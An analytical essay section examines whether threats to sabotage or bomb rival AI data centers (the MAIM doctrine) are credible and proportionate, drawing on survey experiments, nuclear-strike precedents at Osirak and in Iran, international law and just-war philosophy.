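*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) likewise found that Americans support answering a cyberattack in kind. That preference is not absolute, since the paper also notes "some pressure for harsher responses as the severity of an attack increases" (quoted in Atherton, *Ladder Theory Part II*).

Uncertainty can also weaken support for force. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people chose between pairs of scenarios. In one scenario, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China had attacked the United States, and in the other, 40% sure that Britain had. Support for retaliation fell as the government's certainty fell. The respondents knew that an attack had happened and were unsure only who was responsible, whereas everyone may know who is doing a training run and still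 be unsure whether it is dangerous.

None of these experiments involved a peaceful act. In Kreps and Schneider's experiment, most people who read that thousands of their compatriots had been killed still did not support air strikes if the killers had used computers. Support for bombing a company that has killed nobody would presumably be lower, but that is an extrapolation, and people may think about prevention differently from revenge. Surveys about preventive strikes are a closer match. Support of 42% is also not negligible, since a president who wanted to strike might think it was enough.

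The percentages are also not estimates of *q*, because they measure what Americans would support and *q* is what a rival government expects. American opinion affects *q* only if Beijing thinks it restrains Washington, and it has little bearing on whether China would carry out its own threat. The experiments make it more plausible that a provocation's form affects how people respond to it, but they cannot show how much credibility a data center threat loses.

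### Why leaders might strike anyway

A threat can also be believable when *p* is small, if *L* is large enough, and some leaders may come to think that *L* is enormous. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that push states toward preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. According to RAND's version of the research, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which the newsletter Import AI discusses, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. They could believe all of that about a project whose owners have no hostile plans.

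Peaceful intentions may not reassure a frightened rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that preventive war becomes especially plausible if the leading state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Delaney considers one such promise, in which the United States writes into its AI's specifications that the AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government. But Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a country once nobody could resist it. If no promise would, a rival's good behavior now is weak evidence of how it will behave later. This seems to be the best reply to the claim that peaceful acts keep *p* low.

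Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A likely reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and may be strong enough to attack with smaller losses. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends heavily on the trailing state being willing to attack the leader.

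Delaney estimates probabilities for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. The first is a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. China might expect this because a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research, and China will be watching closely. However, even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and many influential people in China appear to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

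The second estimate is a chance of about 60% that China, expecting this, would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. States will take great risks to keep their sovereignty, and China has little reason to trust American restraint. But China would fear retaliation and might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Strikes on civilian AI would also break current norms, though Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

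The third, also about 60%, is the chance that the United States would then back down. Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow its own AI in return. But the United States might move its computing underground or spread it across many sites, or its leaders might think that giving in would look weak. They might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney suggests that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, but then it would have to carry out some attacks to make the threat of worse ones believable.

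Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The figure is rough, since Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent but also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

The estimate also covers more than open strikes. The second claim includes everything from cyberattacks and hidden sabotage to missiles and nuclear detonations, and Delaney thinks the likelihood falls greatly as the methods become more severe. The first two estimates imply a 42% chance of some effective attack. That would exceed the 30% threshold in the worked example if every attack did 10 units of harm, but a cyberattack that did only 4 would need a *q* above 75%. The chance of a missile attack would exceed 30% only if missiles accounted for more than about 70% of the 42%, which is hard to reconcile with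 Delaney's ranking. Washington would also have to believe these estimates to be deterred by them.

Delaney makes an exception for a war over Taiwan, in which further attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Manzo similarly observes that actions that look escalatory in a crisis may look proportionate in a limited war. In the model, an ongoing war lowers *C* because the two countries are already suffering much of the harm of fighting. China's threat would then be easier to believe, but it would come too late to prevent a war.

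## What happened when force was used against civilian nuclear programs?

No government has openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centers to stop an AI project, so there is no direct evidence of how the rival would respond. But states have threatened nuclear programs for decades, and occasionally bombed them, while the programs' owners insisted they were peaceful. Uranium enrichment is the closest parallel to computing because it is a lawful industrial process whose product can be used in a power station or, after further enrichment, in a bomb.

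People who argue about these cases often confuse whether the threat deterred the target with whether the strike delayed the program. A strike can delay a program even though the threat failed to deter the target, and if the threat works, there is no strike to evaluate.

### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the two. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them.

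The table follows 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, through an ideal plant that loses none of the seven.

| Uranium-235 | Example | Atoms left | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | 0% |
| 4.5% | Fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr | 156 | 69% |
| 20% | Fuel for a research reactor in Tehran | 35 | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 12 | 98% |
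| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 8 | 100% |

The plant has to remove 844 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4.5%, but only four to get from 60% to 90%. The last column uses separative work, the engineers' measure of effort, and assumes a more realistic plant whose waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. If *F* kilograms of feed with a uranium-235 fraction *a* yield *P* kilograms of product at *b* and *W* kilograms of waste at *c*, the work is *P*·V(*b*) + *W*·V(*c*) − *F*·V(*a*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

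A country that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment for a bomb, and one that holds uranium enriched to 60% has done nearly all of it. Either country would still have to build a weapon around the material, which takes different skills.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, members without nuclear weapons agree to inspections and promise never to acquire such weapons. The treaty does not mention enrichment. Iran claims that the right includes it, which the United States has disputed. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, which left Iran in a weaker legal position than other countries that enrich, such as Japan.

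Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members keep their commitments. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It must give inspectors design information and accounts of its nuclear material, and let them check both against what is in the buildings. The inspectors cannot stop a country from enriching uranium, but they can tell other countries how much uranium it has and how highly enriched it is. The IAEA's member states have also resolved that "any armed attack on and threat against nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter.

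### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. It did not enrich uranium, but Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons and can also fuel a bomb. Iraq belonged to the NPT, but Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase a step toward an Arab atomic weapon. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating.

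Israeli leaders have long credited the raid with keeping Iraq from getting the bomb. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Los Angeles Times' *‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported that Israeli specialists were convinced that, without the raid, Osirak would by then have produced enough plutonium for nuclear weapons. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked at the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid only set Iraq back, but by enough that it still had no bomb at the time of the 1991 Gulf War and the sanctions and inspections that followed.

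The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb in that time. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). The Iraqis expected about 2, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs 5. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

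Iraq worked much harder on a bomb after the raid. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb went on elsewhere.

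Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best available. Tamsett argues that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb a decade later. Reiter replies that by August 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge and plans to build 1,000 in secret, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

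*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) accepts part of each argument. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also led Iraq to take a slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to having a bomb. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists what they would need to know if they ever got a better reactor.

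Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating. The raid accelerated a weapons program if Hamza is right, and started one if Braut-Hegghammer is right. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, since it was also fighting Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. But the program's growth afterward suggests that the raid did not stop it. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981 that the setback was temporary and that the raid might have heightened Iraq's interest in a bomb.

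Osirak is a poor test of whether threats deter, because Israel had relied on public complaints and covert sabotage and then attacked without warning. Prime Minister Menachem Begin made the open threat afterwards, declaring that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). After the attack, Iraq had every reason to believe the threat, and responded by asking the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to disguise and disperse its facilities. The threat changed where Iraq worked and apparently made it want a bomb more.

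### Iran under threat

In the same 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer predicted that the effect of an attack would depend on how advanced the target's nuclear program was. A country with little more than a research reactor might find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A country that had mastered the whole process but not decided to build a bomb might respond by building one. Braut-Hegghammer gave Iran as the example. For a country between these two stages, either outcome was possible.

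*What Comes After the 12-Day War*, by Suzanne Maloney, recounts that American and Israeli leaders had warned Iran for more than three decades, and that five American presidents had promised to keep it from the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Maloney notes that the first Israeli attack in June 2025 still shocked Tehran. If so, Iran's leaders probably thought an attack fairly unlikely, which is understandable after thirty years of warnings.

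The threats may have helped keep Iran from building a bomb, but they did not stop it from enriching uranium. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. Just before the 2025 strikes, American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever produced. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

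The threats also don't explain well why Iran's enrichment fell and rose when it did, because they continued throughout. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, points out that the United States left the agreement in 2018 despite strong evidence that Iran was complying. Iran then went far beyond the cap. It also cut back inspections in 2021 and removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors then permanently lost track of Iran's centrifuge production. The agreement seems to have restrained Iran more than the threats did, though Iran might not have signed it without them.

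Israel and the United States attacked Iran, which may have thought that stopping just short of a bomb was safe. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), adversaries might leave a country in that position alone for fear that it would rush to build a weapon, or they might attack before it could.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on June 13. Israel began bombing that morning, so the inspectors never went. The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting ended two days later.

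The strikes severely damaged Iran's enrichment program. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The institute's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* judged that Israel and the United States had "effectively destroyed" the program, although stocks of enriched uranium remained. *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion and added that whether Iran rebuilds is a political decision. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped them from enriching. It also says the stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived.

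The strikes delayed Iran's enrichment more than the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program, but they also made the delay hard to measure. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. In February 2026 the agency saw satellite images of regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran refused the agency's request to look inside.

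American and Iranian negotiators were holding indirect talks in Geneva that month. Two days after their February 26 session, the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials, and this time the attack grew into a regional war. Arms control experts quoted by Scientific American called the attack "not justifiable on nonproliferation grounds", partly because there had been reports of progress toward a deal.

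Estimates of what the second campaign achieved differ. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes a May assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that emphasizes wrecked facilities and the deaths of people central to any weapons effort. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reported in June that three months of war had produced no major change in the IAEA's overall assessment. Both assessments can be right, because the institute was judging how well Iran could build a weapon, while the IAEA's main concern is uranium that it cannot find.

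In November the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report described in the Reuters story *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since June 2025 inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. In June 2026 American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press story *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The agency has not been able to confirm what has happened to the stock. On November 11, Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

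After two rounds of bombing, Iran had little reason to think the United States was bluffing when President Trump repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site in central Iran. Iran has cited the threats as a reason to keep inspectors out. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's complaint about Trump's "persistent, explicit, and public threats". On December 7, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not permitted nuclear talks, according to Geo News' *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026). Eslami denied that Pickaxe Mountain held a nuclear facility and invited the Americans to "go and hit that mountain".

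Some of this is surely bravado, and there is no public evidence that Iran has resumed enrichment or decided to build a bomb. Nor is there visible evidence of the acceleration that Braut-Hegghammer feared, though with so few inspections it might go unseen. But the threats have not persuaded Iran to cooperate. Schelling's point about compellence may explain this, since an attack two days after a negotiating session must have made it much harder for Iran to believe that giving way would end the danger.

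Analysts disagree about how the attacks affected nonproliferation in other countries. Foreign Affairs' *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* argues that the lesson for countries that want a bomb is not to wait. Horschig's *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (2025), written before the 2026 war, argues that the system of nonproliferation agreements may be stronger than before. It is too early to tell which view is right, because a country that had decided not to wait would try to hide it.

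### When states attack

Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programs are well known because Israel and the United States bombed them, so they may not be typical. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. An earlier article by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), uses a dataset of attacks, and of plans that governments seriously considered but dropped, from 1941 to 2000. It tests which pairs of countries were most likely to see one attack the other's nuclear program or seriously consider it.

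The best predictor of whether a state would attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, was how threatened it had reason to feel. Both were more likely if the two countries had fought before or had divergent foreign policy interests, or if the country with the program was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that governments would accept serious consequences to stop a program that frightened them enough.

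This gives some support to MAIM's claim that a frightened rival will act. An American government worried about a Chinese AI project would meet all three conditions, at least loosely, since the two countries fought in Korea. But the statistics rest on a small number of events, many of them in the Middle East. They also don't show whether threats deter, because a country that quietly gave up its program for fear of an attack would not be counted as a case of attack. And they include attacks that were only considered. According to Braut-Hegghammer, states often consider such attacks but rarely carry them out. The 2011 brief counts only three targeted attacks outside wider bombing campaigns: on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, on Osirak, and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

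### Enrichment and computing compared

| | Uranium enrichment | AI computing | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal baseline | A right, with conditions attached | No treaty limits training runs | Weaker |
| Agreed thresholds | Measurable percentages | Proposals only | Weaker |
| Inspectors | IAEA, if the state admits them | None | Weaker |
| From civilian to weapon use | More enrichment, then building a bomb | Possibly the same model | More alarming, but harder to obey |
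| Sites | Four declared plants in Iran, some underground | Hundreds of targets, the largest very exposed | Stronger against one site, weaker against a country |
| Rebuilding | Probably years | New chips take time, but models can be copied | Mostly weaker |
| Nuclear-armed target | No | Yes, for the United States and China | Much weaker |

The legal difference matters because a country can break the rules on enrichment. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach the day before Israel attacked in 2025, but no international body could make a similar finding against a company that trains a large model. A breach does not make bombing legal, but Israel lacked even that justification when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was cooperating with inspectors, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487. A country that threatened a data center would be in a legal position more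 like Israel's in 1981 than in 2025. Its one small legal advantage would be that no body like the IAEA has condemned threats against data centers in particular.

Enrichment thresholds and inspections did not make Iran comply, but they did let everyone know what it was doing, and 60% enrichment meant the same thing in Tehran and Washington. Since the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA has been in roughly the same position as anyone watching a foreign data center, able to see the trucks outside but not what is inside. The lack of inspection also hurts the target, because a company that had really stopped a training run would have no inspector to confirm it and might be attacked anyway.

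A country enriching uranium can also stop at a particular level. Iran could stay at 4.5%, or at 60%, and an outsider with access could check. By contrast, an AI model that finds software flaws for a bank may be able to find them for an army without further training. A government that knows this has reason to be alarmed earlier, which makes its threat more sincere. But its rival would have trouble giving up the dangerous model while keeping a useful civilian one, and a threat is of little use if the target can't tell how to comply.

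The strongest point in the threat's favor is that computing is physically exposed. Iran built its Fordow plant so far underground that Israel could not destroy it without American help, but a computing campus that draws as much power as a city is much harder to hide or bury. This advantage might not last. Iraq dispersed its nuclear program after one raid, and companies would have the same incentive. Mazarr also argues that hitting one campus is very different from hitting a superpower's whole AI industry.

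Rebuilding is harder to compare. Saddam could not replace Osirak because France declined to rebuild it, whereas the United States and China have their own engineers, companies and money. By Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, such countries would recover fastest and might come back more determined. A developer can also keep a copy of a half-trained model in another city, which nobody can do with 440.9 kilograms of uranium. On the other hand, a strike on a nuclear program has to delay it by years to be of much use, while a six-month delay could change who wins an AI race in which the leader is only months ahead.

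The most important difference is that a country whose data centers are attacked might have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel bombed them. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program during the Cold War and decided against it, even though China's arsenal was then small or nonexistent. The nuclear precedents are therefore a better guide to what would happen if someone bombed a data center in the Gulf than one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

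## Should proportionality be judged by the act or by the feared catastrophe?

Whether Israel's raid on Osirak looks excessive depends on the comparison. By June 1981 Iraq had bought a reactor and admitted inspectors, and bombing is a drastic response to that. But two minutes of bombing look mild compared with an Iraqi nuclear attack on Tel Aviv.

People arguing about the use of force against data centers judge proportionality in two ways, often without noticing the difference. Act-based proportionality compares a response with what the other side has done. Training a model injures nobody, so almost any use of force would be disproportionate by this standard. Harm-based proportionality compares the response with the harm it should avert, so destroying a nearly empty building could be a modest precaution if the finished model might kill millions of people.

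Judging proportionality only by what someone has already done ignores the danger posed by a person loading a rifle to shoot a neighbor. But judging it by feared harm lets a sufficiently frightened government justify a great deal, including things it wanted to do anyway.

### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja try to satisfy both measures, the act and the feared catastrophe, by describing the act differently. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. It might even undermine nuclear deterrence, which now stops great powers from destroying one another. Its rivals would see its monopoly on superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, whatever it promised. On this view, the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and a rival that threatens sabotage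 is trying to preserve a balance of power.

Hendrycks and Khoja were answering *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They quote it as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression".

The RAND critics also object that a state enforcing MAIM would decide, on its own intelligence, that a rival's research had become intolerable. Mazarr, summarizing the commentary in a later essay, doubts that such intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack, so the threat might fail when it was most needed. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war that neither wanted.

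Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack early even if no one had published a doctrine. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that MAIM creates instability, but it does not show that the attack would be justified, since a predictable attack can still be wrongful.

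The act-of-war argument also depends heavily on the word "bid". Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as a response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which makes aggression part of the definition. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier companies plan to automate AI research, and these companies presumably hope to make money from it. The same project could therefore be a bid for dominance or a business plan, depending only on the intentions of its owner or the owner's government.

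Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a state keeps hardening its project and refuses transparency and negotiations despite limited sabotage, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a peaceful owner would also harden a site after it was sabotaged. Refusing inspection is somewhat better evidence, although Iran has cited American threats as a reason to keep inspectors out.

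Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would bring absolute hegemony. If he is right, there may be no identifiable bid for hegemony to punish or prevent.

The argument also covers only the half of MAIM's dilemma in which the developer keeps control of its AI. A government that loses control has not tried to dominate anyone, and its own citizens could be among the first victims. Stopping it by force might be justified as an emergency measure, but calling its negligence an act of war greatly stretches the term.

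### The law of striking first

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) sets out the basic rules. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" between states. The two settled exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

The UN Charter's ban on force covers threats as well as attacks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be illegal, so is a threat to use it. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that a coast guard vessel had threatened force, contrary to the Charter, when it ordered an oil rig to leave waters disputed by Guyana and Suriname. The International Law Association calls that ruling controversial, but the case is an unusually close parallel to threatening a peaceful commercial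 operation.

"Force" here means armed or physical force. When states drafted the UN Charter, they rejected proposals to include economic pressure, so a country that used AI to ruin every competitor economically would not have used force. Retaliation is unlawful, so bombing a data center to punish a country for a model it has already finished would be hard to defend, even if the model was dangerous.

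Lawyers who accept that a state may sometimes strike first usually begin with the *Caroline*, an steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force must not be unreasonable or excessive.

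A long training run leaves time for deliberation and may leave a choice of means. The International Law Association interprets "no choice of means" to require that no peaceful measure would be effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient as an alternative to an all-out race. If a state could protect itself in a way like this, a strike would be unnecessary and the question of proportionality would not arise.

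Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, gave the classic account of proportionality in 1980, while the International Law Commission was drafting rules on state responsibility. The Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980) records his warning against requiring a defender's force to match the attacker's. He argued that a defender may use whatever force is reasonably needed to repel the attack and prevent it from succeeding. Another member, Willem Riphagen, agreed and observed that aggressors often suffer more harm than they meant to inflict. The International Law Association likewise rejects "equivalence of scale" and weighs the harm done in self-defense against the legitimate aim of stopping the attack.

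Ago's account largely judges proportionality by the harm to be averted, but only once an attack has begun. Lawyers look at the other side's act to decide whether a state may use force at all, and at the harm to be averted to decide how much. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage is proportionate addresses how much force is acceptable without establishing that any is, and Ago's account does not help them establish it. Stephen Schwebel, who supported Ago on proportionality, thought the International Law Commission should not try to settle whether preventive self-defense was lawful.

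Paul Reuter, another member, gave an example closer to computing, in which a satellite broadcasts programs that stir up unrest in another country, and that country destroys the satellite and claims self-defense against cultural or political aggression. Reuter was not sure the broadcasts counted as an armed attack. The case for self-defense against a training run is weaker, because the satellite is already causing unrest, while the harm feared from the training run has not happened.

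Most international lawyers still reject preventive force. The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007), a resolution by an association of leading scholars, limits self-defense to an actual or "manifestly imminent" armed attack. It recognizes no legal basis for preventive self-defense and leaves more distant threats to the Security Council. The resolution is not binding, but its reasoning is widely shared. Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", and if forecasts were enough to justify force, each state could decide for itself when the ban applied.

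The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of international law and cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts would let a state act in its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack was not about to happen. That could help a state whose rival would soon be beyond its reach, but the experts also required the attacker to be clearly committed to an attack, and a company training a model usually is not.

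A better precedent for the fear of lost control may be the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker that Britain bombed in 1967 outside British territorial waters, hoping to burn the oil that was fouling the English coast. Nobody was aboard, and there was no international protest. Lawyers often discuss the case under a separate plea of necessity, which can excuse a normally unlawful act in an emergency. Under the International Law Commission's draft, that plea could not excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression. The case is also very different from a strike on a data centre, which would hit an occupied building on a rival's territory.

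The remaining legal route is the Security Council, but MAIM could never use it against the United States, China or Russia, because each has a veto. Yudkowsky's proposal has a better chance there, because a coalition of great powers could ask the Council to authorize a strike on a country outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty in the same spirit, allows force as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. That force is meant to be aimed narrowly at preventing superintelligence and to stop once the threat has gone. Those limits fit well with necessity and with Ago's view of proportionality, but they don't solve the problem of countries that never signed.

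### Walzer, Luban and McMahan

Law can lag behind morality, so a strike might be unlawful and still be right. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the *Caroline* standard is too strict. He would allow a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. His main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and massed its army in Sinai.

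Walzer rejects preventive wars fought to preserve a balance of power, because a neighbor does no wrong merely by growing stronger, and power shifts so often that a right to resist each shift would lead to endless wars. This poses a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend sabotage on the grounds that it maintains "some balance of power". A training run might count as preparation, and waiting might be very dangerous, but Walzer also requires a manifest intent to injure before a state may strike first, and that is usually absent.

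A defender of MAIM could reply that a state that lets its neighbor grow stronger can normally still fight later, though at worse odds, whereas superintelligence might make later resistance impossible. That would greatly strengthen the case against waiting. One might reasonably accept weaker evidence of intent when a mistake would be permanent, but it would still be odd to accept none.

David Luban, in his 2004 article *Preventive War*, is more open to prevention than Walzer. He suggests that the probability of an attack can matter more than its date, since an attack that is almost certain next year may be a better reason to act than one that is barely possible tomorrow. But he opposes a general right to preventive war because it would make war too common. Under such a right, two rivals would become legitimate targets for each other, which would give each another reason to strike first. He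 accepts a narrower right for a state threatened by a "rogue state", which he identifies by traits such as its militarism, ideology, record of violence and growing capacity to do harm.

This exception might cover an unmonitored North Korean data center. It is much less useful between the United States and China, because officials in each country could call the other a rogue and neither country would accept the description.

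Jeff McMahan's 2006 essay *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* focuses on the people a preventive attack would kill. He argues that people lose their protection against defensive violence by being responsible for an unjust threat. Many of the soldiers who would die in a preventive war have not yet contributed to one. McMahan does not rule out preventive war, because some people may already be responsible for planning aggression, and killing innocent people may occasionally be the lesser evil.

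By this reasoning, officials plotting to dominate the world might be legitimate targets, but a technician who repairs cooling pumps for a cloud company would not be. A strike that killed the technician would need a lesser-evil justification. Philosophers who accept such justifications usually require the harm averted to be much greater than the harm inflicted.

### Counting expected deaths

Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people, which is 100,000 expected deaths. A strike would kill 200 people and carry a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 50 million, which is 200 + 500,000 = 500,200 expected deaths. Even if the strike removed all of the project's risk, it would cause about five times as many expected deaths as it prevented.

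| Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 100,000 | 500,200 |
| 1% | All | 1,000,000 | 500,200 |
| 1% | Half | 500,000 | 500,200 |

At 1% the conclusion reverses if the strike removes the whole risk, and the two sides are almost even if it removes half. The 200 people killed in the building hardly affect the totals. The result depends almost entirely on two small probabilities, of a catastrophe and of a war, and a government could easily be wrong about either by a factor of ten. How well it could estimate the danger of a particular training run is a separate problem.

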